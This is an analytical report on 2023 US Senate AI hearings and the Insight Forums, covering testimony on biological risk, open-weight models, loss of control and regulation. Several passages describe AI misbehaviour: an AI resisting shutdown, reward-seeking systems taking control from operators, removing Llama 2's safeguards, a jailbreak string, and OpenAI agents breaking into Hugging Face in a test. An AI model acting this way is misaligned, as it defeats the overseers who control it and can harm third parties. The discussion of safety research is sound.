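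Hawley asked why nobody had publicised the deal at the time. Amodei said he could not speak for Google. Hawley then asked whether there were plans to build Claude into Google's search engine. Amodei said twice that this was not happening at present, but he did not say whether anyone planned it.

Hawley worried that a search engine with such a model and data on millions of voters could learn which arguments each voter found most persuasive. Amodei pointed to Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic trains it to follow, which include not producing misinformation. Hawley asked whether Anthropic also told Claude not to help massive companies make a profit, but went on before Amodei could answer.

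The Information, a technology news site, headlined its report "Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship". Hawley argued that what a company considers ethical depends on who owns it, and that a firm that depends on advertising would see nothing wrong in holding people's attention by any means. This is a fair objection to relying on a developer's own principles. It also applied to the biology study, for which the senators had only Anthropic's word. Hawley did not make that connection or ask whether Anthropic would gain from the rules Amodei was recommending.

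Amodei also testified that Anthropic did not train its models on publicly available information. He probably meant to say private information, since language models learn largely from public text, but nobody asked him about it.

### Chips, Taiwan and workers in Kenya

Amodei had asked for the supply chain to be secured to keep American technology away from adversaries. Hawley took up the supply chain in his second round, but asked where America's own chips came from and whether Congress should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that.

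Hawley then asked what would happen to AI if China successfully invaded Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes much of the world's advanced chips. Russell said an invasion the next day would leave the United States in "a huge amount of trouble". He understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories, so China would not simply take them over. Hawley thought even this best case was grim and called for the United States to decouple its supply chain from China's.

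Amodei repeated his warning that some "very scary applications" might be two to three years away, and said that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven. Hawley welcomed the point, but it doesn't quite follow, because American factories would protect the country's supply of chips without stopping a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon.

Hawley next brought up a Wall Street Journal article from that morning about contractors in Kenya, who had screened out descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI and said the work had traumatised them. He said more than 1,000 people had worked on the project, for average pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed less of this labour because one copy of its AI could help train another. He believed that more than 75 per cent of its contractors' workers were in the United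 States and Canada, all of them paid above California's minimum wage.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell chose creating an agency and removing systems that broke the rules, Bengio chose spending on safety, and Amodei chose testing. Hawley did not press them on how their ideas would work. He then asked whether AI companies should pay people for using their personal data, and Bengio said it is often impossible to trace a model's output to a particular piece of data.

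### Blumenthal's response to the warnings

Blumenthal accepted the warnings before the witnesses had spoken. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and that even when he described its benefits, they pictured a machine out of control. His own examples included an AI programmed to resist being turned off and one that responded with nuclear weapons to an attack that had never happened. He wanted the new regulatory agency to invest in countermeasures to such systems as well as write rules, which was similar to Bengio's proposal. He also still worried about job losses, his greatest fear in May.

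His first question was nevertheless about the 2024 election, because he thought nothing focused Congress's attention better. Russell described how a model could read everything a person had published, write disinformation aimed at that person, and do the same "for a million people before lunch". Bengio proposed that social media companies should open accounts only for people who had proved their identity. Russell also complained that dozens of coalitions were drawing up their own standards for labelling AI content. Blumenthal took this as an argument for a single body to set and enforce the rules.

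He was more sceptical about recalls. As Connecticut's attorney general he had often seen consumers ignore them, and he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. The comparison with consumer goods is imperfect, because a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers without its customers having to do anything. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back.

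Blumenthal briefly dismissed a pause during a discussion of job training. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared the industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. He did not say whether a pause would be a good idea, though in May he had argued that it would let the country's adversaries get ahead. Bengio and Russell, both witnesses at the hearing, had signed the pause letter, but he moved on to foreign competitors without asking either of them about it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had published the letter, claimed in a statement that day that the public favoured a pause by five to one.

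### "Perhaps just a couple of years away"

Blumenthal began his second round by telling the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI. He thought it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". He then described an AI that might decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether people could take countermeasures.

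None of the three had given that date. Amodei replied that the biological risks were likely to come in two to three years, and that the risks from truly autonomous models were further off, though perhaps not by "a whole lot". Bengio said the timing was very uncertain because nobody can predict research, and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Russell talked about mathematical guarantees of safety and did not mention dates.

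Blumenthal seems to have merged two forecasts. In his opening remarks, he said that "a number of you" expected the worst biological dangers in two years. Only Amodei had given a timeframe for those dangers, and he was talking about people misusing AI. By the second round of questions, Blumenthal was applying roughly the same timeframe to machines that act by themselves, which Amodei had classed as a long-term risk.

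The corrections were easy to miss because Amodei began his answer with "Yes" and Bengio with "I completely agree", and both gave their dates in the middle of longer remarks about measurement and regulation. Blumenthal had asked about countermeasures, so disputing the date meant returning to the premise of his question and contradicting a sympathetic chair. Blumenthal never revised his summary. Taken literally, it meant superhuman AI by about the middle of 2025, which did not happen, and anyone who relies on it will wrongly attribute that failed prediction to the witnesses.

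*Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a summary Senator Richard Blumenthal's office issued the next day, repeated his examples of what superhuman AI might do but left out both his estimate and Bengio's much wider range.

### The evidence nobody questioned

No senator challenged the evidence for catastrophic risk. None asked Amodei how his experts had scored the models' answers, or whether someone with a search engine could have done as well. None asked Bengio for the calculations behind his claim that good regulation could make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, or asked Russell how he had arrived at his estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

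Blumenthal came closest to questioning the methods of Anthropic's study when he asked about testers' qualifications. He contrasted Anthropic's "world-class biosecurity experts" with an unnamed company that he believed had used graduate students for the same job. Amodei agreed, though he cared more about keeping the tests up to date. Blumenthal treated Anthropic's study as sound, but he mentioned that he and Amodei had discussed it before the hearing, so he may have heard more about its methods in private.

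The senators treated open-weight models similarly. Bengio quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Blumenthal called the comparison apt and said he had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer. He did not ask how dangerous a model had to be before the comparison applied. Amodei urged the senators to confront advocates of open models with the safety problem, but none were on the panel.

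This was partly because the senators knew their limits. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*, published in May 2023, Blumenthal acknowledged that Congress lacked expertise in AI, and Hawley said of possible guardrails, "Nobody knows, right?" The Information found legislators "surprisingly up-to-date" in July, because Blumenthal asked about Auto-GPT and Hawley about that day's news from Kenya. But a senator who follows the news closely may still be unable to examine a technical forecast. Blumenthal and Hawley had also already decided that they wanted a law.

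Seven weeks later, the subcommittee heard the opposite view from William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. Dally, too, worked for a company with a stake in the rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing, he testified that uncontrollable AGI was "science fiction, not reality". He reasoned that humans would always decide how much power to give AI models. Bengio had argued in July that a capable system might take actions nobody had authorised. The two men appeared on different days, so neither had to respond to the other's argument.

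Senators could also ask for details in writing after the hearing. Blumenthal kept the July record open for two weeks and said he might send questions himself. The printed record's table of contents lists no written questions, and its appendix contains only the three prepared statements and the article about Kenyan workers that Hawley submitted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing has no questions or answers either. Either nobody sent any or the committee did not publish them. After the May hearing, by contrast, four senators sent written questions, which the committee printed with the replies, and all three September witnesses also answered written questions.

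### How the press reported the hearing

Many news reports concentrated on biological attack, which had taken up much of Amodei's opening statement but only a small part of the questioning. Diane Bartz of Reuters, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, wrote that senators of both parties had expressed alarm about it. In the transcript, only Blumenthal did so, and neither Republican who spoke mentioned biological weapons. Bartz also quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps in making a biological weapon, but she omitted his qualification that they did so "incompletely and unreliably". She did report that AI could not yet help build such a weapon.

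Her article quotes Blumenthal as saying in his opening remarks that the experts building these systems "are warning of human extinction". Neither the official transcript nor the one Hendrix published contains those words, which may come from a prepared text. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) is the Reuters story under a headline that added the possibility of human extinction.

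Fox News reported little besides Amodei's testimony, and The Washington Times (2023) also covered his biology study at length. Both included his qualification. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also attributed to Amodei a warning that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence. At the hearing, however, Bengio was the one who said he had shortened his estimate for human-level AI.

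The emphasis on biology is understandable, because Amodei had named a specific weapon and a date only a few years away, which is easier to put in a headline than Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. The subject was still current in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft again warned Congress about AI and biological weapons, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

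Some outlets gave more context. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indiana business newspaper IBJ, noted that not all researchers accepted such short timelines, and that sceptics thought exaggerated claims about AI could help companies sell it. No senator had raised either point with the witnesses.

IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*, written for privacy professionals, led with the legislative proposals. It described a general consensus for a new federal agency, even though it quoted Amodei saying he was agnostic about one. LBCI's *AI leaders warn Senate of twin risks* (2023), which reposted the opening of a TechCrunch article, summarised the witnesses' advice as acting soon "but with a light touch". That summary fits poorly with the panel's requests for licences, forced recalls and a kill switch.

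The senators' own accounts differed as much as the newspapers'. Blumenthal's office put election security first and rogue AI second. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, listed Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains, and offshored jobs, and did not mention catastrophic risk. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the witnesses and senators for substantively discussing existential risk and collected quotations on threats to global security. Its two quotations from Hawley were about corporate power and whether the Senate would act.

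## How the Insight Forums ran, and the early disputes over catastrophic risk

Unlike the July hearing, the Insight Forums have no official transcript to check news reports against, and the hosts kept reporters out of nearly all of the discussion. The available accounts are prepared statements, remarks to reporters and the recollections of attendees, some of them anonymous.

### The format and the objections to it

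At the first forum, on 13 September, 22 guests addressed senators in the Kennedy Caucus Room. Each guest had three minutes to speak, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Schumer moderated a three-hour morning session, and Rounds took over the questions after an hour's break. Elizabeth Warren told reporters that other senators could not ask questions in the morning, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Press Herald. The guests' remarks would have filled a little over an hour at three minutes each, so the rest of the morning's discussion depended largely on what Schumer chose to ask.

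Later forums were shorter, with the second lasting three hours and the fourth two. Without the timed rounds of a hearing, some guests spoke far more than others. Several people who attended the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI sells facial recognition software, got a notable amount of time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in banking but had no chance to raise her hand again.

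Schumer had argued in June that committee hearings were too slow for AI, and he presented the forums as a way to "supercharge" the committees' work. According to an NPR story on Michigan Public (2023), he planned to tell the first guests that senators needed help both from the people who build AI and from "those who are asking tough questions". This need explains the guest list better than it explains why the forums were private, since a committee can also invite developers and critics. The forums were private so that guests would speak more candidly and senators would have less reason to perform for the cameras.

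Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but objected to the secrecy and to senators being kept silent. She said the people of her state "did not send me here not to ask questions", and complained that there was "no interaction". In Tech Brew (2023) she accused technology billionaires of wanting to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked". Hawley, whose subcommittee had held a public hearing on AI the day before, refused to attend. Confino (2023), writing for Fortune, reported that he objected to a gathering of monopolists. Confino also reported Schumer's defence that the subject was highly technical and that the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, offered a precedent.

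Technical difficulty is a good reason to brief senators in private, but not a reason to withhold a transcript afterwards. On the other hand, the five senators at the July hearing could ask questions but never challenged the evidence for catastrophic risk. The first forum also reached more than 50 senators. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters that she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

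### How far to trust the accounts

A guest's published statement is good evidence of the position the guest wanted to be known for. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". But Meta labelled the text "as prepared for delivery", so it shows what he planned to say and leaves out any unplanned replies to other guests.

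Senators described the event on the record, but they had reasons to praise or criticise it. Schumer, the host, came out "exhilarated" and said the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished", while Warren said she had seen no interaction at all. The attendance is also uncertain. Schumer told reporters that more than 60 senators had come, the figure Axios (2023) gives. Miller counted more than 65, and the Washington Post, also citing Schumer, reported more than two-thirds of the Senate, which would be at least 67. People came and went during a long day, so these may all be honest counts made at different times.

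Two guests, Tristan Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin, described the meeting in their podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023). Harris co-founded the centre, which campaigns for the regulation of social media. They gave their account under their own names, but they had come to the forum to persuade senators, and the account is their side of the story. The centre also corrected Harris's claim in the episode that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could not find security flaws in computer code.

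Anonymous sources revealed disagreements that the official statements left out. The Associated Press' source stayed anonymous because of the forum's rules. Readers cannot tell what an anonymous source stood to gain from talking, so these accounts are most credible where several people agree or where someone involved publicly confirms part of the story.

On the eve of the first forum, Fortune wrongly described the meetings as classified. Guests released their speeches and discussed the day on podcasts, which they could hardly have done if the meetings had been classified. The writer may have confused the forums with the briefings held for all senators earlier that year, one of which was classified, according to Michigan Public.

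### The first forum

Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters that "every single person" raised a hand, according to the official transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, and The Washington Post reported the same. The agreement was striking because the guests included both Musk and the president of the country's main union federation, but the question was so broad that their answers revealed little about their disagreements.

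Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, could raise his hand even though he opposed licensing. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others preferred existing ones such as NIST. Another Associated Press report, in Fortune (2023), described the executives as having "loosely endorsed" regulation. Harris, in Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, found the unity hopeful but said the guests had not discussed in detail how to regulate.

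Musk and Eric Schmidt raised the danger AI posed to human existence, according to the person who spoke to the Associated Press. Confino quotes Musk as putting the chance that AI would kill everyone "above zero". Musk also told reporters that the industry needed "a referee". Schumer confirmed that guests had mentioned "doomsday scenarios" but did not describe any. He used the phrase twice, each time at the end of a list that began with bias and jobs.

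His argument for binding rules applied to every item on the list. He said some companies would restrain themselves but "rogue companies" would not, and competition would then push the others to lower their standards to match. This is a stronger case for regulation than the show of hands, because it gives even a well-meaning developer a reason to want the law to bind its rivals. Attendees also told the Washington Post that there was some agreement on the need for an international agency like those for nuclear power, which Altman had proposed in his Senate testimony.

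Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who works on AI bias and auditing, wanted to move the discussion away from doomsday scenarios. She told the Washington Post that she had tried to counter the idea that AI would become dangerous by working too well for its makers to control. She was more concerned about systems that companies were already using and that made mistakes, especially about people who were poorly represented in the data. She pointed out that GPT-4 had done well on the entrance exam for American medical schools, but that this did not make it fit to answer medical questions. Someone would have to test it in a healthcare setting, where IBM's Watson had failed.

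Raji's and Musk's concerns are compatible, since a system can make elementary mistakes in a clinic and still be dangerously good at something else. But they call for different tests. An auditor following Raji would measure how a product performs where people use it, while a test for catastrophic risk looks for abilities the developer may never have intended. Her point about exams also applies to warnings of catastrophe. The 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model that answers biology questions correctly may be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

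### Harris and Zuckerberg on Llama 2

The sharpest reported exchange of the day was about Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released in July. Harris said his team had removed Meta's safety controls within a few hours for less than $1,000, and that the model then produced instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post attributed this account to two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and Meta declined to comment.

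The exchange almost certainly took place. Harris gave the Post a statement accusing Meta of having "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'", and the Center for Humane Technology advertised its podcast episode partly as an account of criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Two senators who were there later gave reporters a similar version, also anonymously, and remembered the forum moving straight on to the next speaker without anyone probing the claim.

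Harris had good grounds for saying that outsiders could cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but whether Llama 2 could have helped an attacker is much less certain. To establish that this created a new danger, he would also have needed to show that the instructions were accurate, complete and hard to find elsewhere. The Post's report mentions no expert who had checked them.

Other evidence from the period favours Zuckerberg on this point. Amodei's testimony and RAND's later experiment both suggest that that summer's models gave would-be attackers little reliable help, although RAND did not test Harris's altered version of Llama 2.

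But Zuckerberg's reply applied only to Llama 2 at that time. It becomes weaker as models improve, and Meta could not take Llama 2 back if the reply turned out to be wrong. His prepared remarks made a broader case for open source, which he said "democratizes access" to AI and helps smaller competitors. Altman, taking a position between the two men, told reporters that publishing some models was fine, but that developers might not want to publish some future ones and should evaluate models as they went along.

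### The second forum

The second forum, on 24 October, dealt with innovation, which Schumer called "our north star for AI" (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). It attracted less attention than the first, though a reporter saw Warren and other senators going in. The 21 guests included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who held nearly opposite views on whether to slow AI down.

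Tegmark had helped write the pause letter. The week before the forum, Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that, as Miller read it, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Andreessen argued that AI will save lives, so people who slow it down are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented.

Supporters of either position can defend it by counting lives, and the result depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood. If the risk is negligible, even a short delay to a medical discovery leads to deaths without preventing any. If the risk is a few per cent and a pause would give researchers time to reduce it, the pause could save far more lives than it loses. Andreessen's argument therefore works only if AI poses little danger, and a pause makes sense only if researchers can use the time to make AI safer.

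Senator Schumer's office published written statements that guests brought to the forum, including Andreessen's, but these don't show how the guests answered each other. Miller's account of the discussion relied on other people in the room and attributed no remark there to Andreessen or Tegmark.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, said the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the first forum's show of hands had settled whether to regulate. He heard business guests ask for "rules of the road" too, and considered the rest "a question of degree". That description understates the gap, because a duty to label AI-generated images and a ban on training the most powerful models are both regulation, but only the ban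 would do much about loss of control.

The next day Schumer told the Senate that everyone at the forum had agreed government "has to be involved on AI". Guests could agree with this for very different reasons. The industry's representatives, for example, had talked mostly about public money for research, which is also a form of government involvement. Reeve Givens thought the case for funding appealed to Schumer, who saw the forums as AI's equivalent of the CHIPS Act. The guests also discussed open-source models, both as a national security problem and as an opportunity for American companies.

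### The other forums

Catastrophic risk then received very little attention until December. Miller's accounts of forums three to seven, on subjects from jobs to copyright, include no discussion of extinction or loss of control. When Schumer (2023) spoke of a "very real and pressing risk" in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks Third AI Insight Forum*, he meant the risk to workers. The sixth forum came closest to the subject when it discussed open-source models. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told Miller that AI did pose future security risks but that blaming them on open source was a "red herring". Fewer senators were attending by the fourth forum. Jason Oxman, who spoke there, estimated in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* that about ten had joined the four hosts, on an afternoon when the Senate was voting. The ninth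 forum, on national security, dealt mainly with competition with China and how the armed forces could adopt AI faster, and guests spent little time on the dangers of faster adoption.

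## The forum on doomsday scenarios, 6 December 2023

The eighth Insight Forum was the only one of the nine about catastrophic risk. It ran from 10:30 to 12:30 on a Wednesday, according to The Hill, in the same Senate room as the first forum. Schumer and Young led the hour on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the hour on remedies. The room was more crowded than usual, but mostly with guests and congressional staff. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts, the Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, and they may not have stayed for the whole forum.

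In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" of what guardrails, "if any", the country needed. He wondered how many more breakthroughs stood between ChatGPT and superintelligent AI, how AI systems would affect each other as people supervised them less, and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did.

He also asked the guests for new metaphors because he was tired of hearing AI compared to fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. He thought AI was riskier than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. In written statements prepared before he asked, Andrew Ng had compared AI to electricity, Russell had compared it to nuclear power, and Bengio had compared it to uranium.

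### The p(doom) round

Schumer then asked all 17 guests to state their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for AGI in 30 seconds or less. Some participants told Miller it was "surreal" to hear the question in a Senate forum. Nobody has published a full list of the answers, and the few publicly known ones come from people who spoke to Miller afterwards.

Malo Bourgon of MIRI saw little point in refining his double-digit estimate. He told Miller that the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) were all "unacceptably high" risks. MIRI later gave a much higher figure, saying its research leaders would put the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments did not respond aggressively and soon.

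Hodan Omaar of ITIF gave no number but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were deciding what would happen, not predicting the weather. A p(doom) combines a judgment about how dangerous the technology is with one about how well people will respond. Someone who expects strict laws may give a low number while agreeing with Bourgon about the danger. MIRI's later figure avoids this problem because it assumes a weak response.

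Russell linked the answers of zero to financial interest and was surprised that the senators had invited the people who gave them. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI had as large a financial interest as almost anyone there, and both wrote that catastrophic risk was serious. The belief could also come before the interest, since people who think AI is safe are more willing to invest in it. In his statement, Ng instead accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to keep out competitors, and non-profits of exaggerating it to raise money. According to Miller's sources, those present quickly dismissed the idea that regulatory capture was behind the warnings.

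### Bengio, Russell and Bourgon on loss of control

Participants could submit up to five pages in advance, and these statements are much fuller than the accounts of the discussion. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described several ways in which an AI system could end up with harmful goals:

- A person might deliberately tell it to put its own survival first. Some AI researchers had publicly hoped that machines would replace humanity, and Bengio wanted to make acting on that wish a crime.
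- Developers might fail to give it the goals they intended. Researchers had already found a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its restrictions.
- Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, so the model might come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to secure it.

He also described how people could lose control of AI without it going rogue. Organisations might hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than people and because their competitors are doing the same. Eventually, checking those decisions properly would be too expensive.

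Bengio admitted there was a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory, but he considered catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

In December Bengio asked for more than he had in July. He proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic AI should have to demonstrate that it was safe before fully training it, and that a regulator should hold an off-switch that nobody could reverse. The regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, would decide whether a powerful model could be published. Bengio argued that requiring companies to prove safety would push them to invest in alignment research, whereas they would have little reason to look for faults if the government had to find them.

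It is not clear how a developer could provide such proof, because Bengio also wrote that people often do not know a system's properties until they have built it. He suggested using the amount of computation as a rough guide to which systems might be dangerous. That would help a regulator choose which systems to examine, but it would not show whether they were safe. A developer would probably have to argue from smaller models. Kaplan described research of this kind at Anthropic, which planned to train harmful tendencies, such as deception, into models too weak to be dangerous and measure how those tendencies changed with model size.

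Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He quoted a 1951 lecture in which Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Most of his requests repeated his July testimony, but he added that, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, each copy should have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

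Anyone able to alter a model could probably remove that code. Russell wrote in the same statement that it was "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. His proposal would work on copies that nobody tampers with, but it would not stop people determined to misuse a model.

### Bourgon's proposals

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, went further than anyone else, arguing that once scientists automate a mental task, as they did with chess, machines soon become permanently better at it than people. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power.

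Developers would not know how to control such machines, because they "grow" AI systems by training them and don't understand the result. MIRI had worked on alignment for more than a decade and thought a solution might take generations. Bourgon wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built AI smarter than people before solving alignment, though he did not think the systems of 2023 threatened humanity's existence.

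His argument that extinction is likely, not merely possible, rests on an analogy. People have wiped out many other species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. This shows that a more intelligent species can be deadly without malice, but not how likely an AI system is to have goals that conflict with human needs, or to pursue them on such a scale. Bengio worried about the same technical problems but drew a weaker conclusion.

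Bourgon knew that his ultimate aims would need "unprecedented feats of global coordination", so he also suggested steps that Congress could take sooner. Several of these involved the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had just announced within the Department of Commerce.

| Area | Earlier steps | Ultimate aim |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for American companies | Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, with results sent to the AI Safety Institute; power for the institute to stop development in a national security emergency; clearer liability; money for research on testing | A new office that monitors AI risks and licenses frontier development |
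| International agreement | A study of keeping powerful chips in large data centres where governments can enforce rules; research on how to verify what a group of computers is doing | A coalition whose members do not build AI smarter than people, or allow anyone else to, until scientists agree that it is safe |
| Hardware | A register of advanced chips, recording their location, owner and use; more money to enforce export controls | All frontier AI hardware in a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces |

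The plan depends on hardware being the hardest part of AI training to obtain. Bourgon wanted coalition members to stop other countries from importing advanced chips or building factories to make them, which he thought would make it essentially impossible to train such systems elsewhere. But Amodei had told the Senate that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient every year. If so, the same chips can train a more capable model each year, and the coalition would have to keep tightening its limits. American export controls also did not stop Chinese companies from producing the highest-scoring open-weight models by 2026.

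Bourgon would have had an especially hard time winning support for his refusal to exempt armed forces. That afternoon the same four senators hosted the forum on national security, where many of the technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI".

Bengio and Russell later moved closer to his position. In 2025 they signed a statement on superintelligence that set nearly the same condition as his coalition did.

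### Anthropic and OpenAI

Kaplan's predictions were more cautious than Bourgon's. He noted that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, but he thought the trends justified preparation. The computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more.

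Kaplan offered senators Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, as a prototype for regulation. The policy assigned each model a safety level, loosely based on the government's rules for handling dangerous biological material. More dangerous models required stricter precautions, and Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models if its precautions fell behind. He hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and compete to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow a company to move on to its next model.

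Bourgon cited this policy as an example of what would not be enough. He thought that the financial incentive to keep building more capable models, even ones that posed severe risks, was "nigh-insurmountable", and that governments had to require safeguards. Anthropic's partial retreat in 2026 from its promise to pause supports his argument.

Kaplan also hoped to train models by teaching them good ways of working instead of rewarding only the final result. He called this perhaps the most promising way to build safe systems with abilities up to and somewhat beyond human level. Rewards for results remained important to the industry, however, and they carry a risk of the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attackers, who seemed interested in how their test was scored.

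*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) described OpenAI's new Preparedness team, which Mądry led. The team would measure and forecast catastrophic risks in four areas: persuasion aimed at individuals, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting autonomously. It would also look for dangers nobody had thought of. Mądry wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements, as did many sceptics.

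Mądry did not ask Congress for anything, although Altman had proposed a licensing agency seven months earlier. The following year OpenAI removed him from the role and gave him a job focused on AI reasoning, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut. The company said he would still work on AI safety. In 2026 OpenAI was still rating its models under a later version of the framework he had been developing.

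### The evidence on biology

Rocco Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing language models since February 2023, and Anthropic was the first developer to approach it. This work was probably the basis for Amodei's forecast in July. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) includes some of the detail that Amodei had left out.

His team wrote several dozen questions about knowledge an attacker might lack. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. The team also asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that models able to truly help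 an attacker might exist within a year.

He cautioned that a correct answer from a model might not help an attacker, who might also find it in a library. RAND was running an experiment with his team that could test this. Its preliminary results suggested that groups with a model did better than groups with only the internet at planning the operational side of an attack, but not the scientific side. Few teams had taken part, and RAND's 2024 report found no significant difference between the groups' scores. Casagrande told senators that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment.

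Titus (2023), a biotechnology specialist at the University of Southern California, asked in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* how much AI added to existing risk. He wrote that he had put this question to many teams testing AI and that, to his knowledge, none had made the comparison. Casagrande's statement for the same meeting described such a comparison.

Titus also proposed his own doomsday scenario, in which fear leads governments to restrict AI in biology and people die because new medicines come too late. He wanted economists, doctors and patients to help weigh that harm. The 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues was much closer to what Casagrande and Titus had asked for. It found no significant benefit, which counts against Casagrande's one-year estimate, at least for beginners.

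### Ng, Casado and Omaar against alarm

Andrew Ng, who ran the investment firm AI Fund, could see no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, showed how he thought people should estimate the risk. He divided an AI takeover within the next 100 years into steps:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
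- Other leading systems fail to notice it, or fail to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, but believed the true risk was "vanishingly small".

His method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but the answer depends almost entirely on guesses. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times his figure. The calculation also covers only one scenario and leaves out the gradual handover of decisions that Bengio described.

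Some of Ng's reasons for his low numbers are weak. He wrote that advanced systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm, but a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. He also expected other AI systems to help stop a rogue one, which is less likely if developers train them in similar ways and they share the same flaw. In the Hugging Face attack, more than half of the agents joined in, though all of them belonged to one company.

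Ng wanted Congress to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared a large model to a powerful electric motor, which can drive a car or a dangerous machine. A government regulates the car and the machine, not the motor's horsepower. He therefore rejected Bengio's idea of using the amount of computation to judge a model's danger. He preferred stricter rules for products with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than one with 100.

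Under Ng's definition, a model that a company is still testing in its own data centre is not yet an application, so his rules would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Unlike a motor, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, an AI agent can cause harm before it becomes a product.

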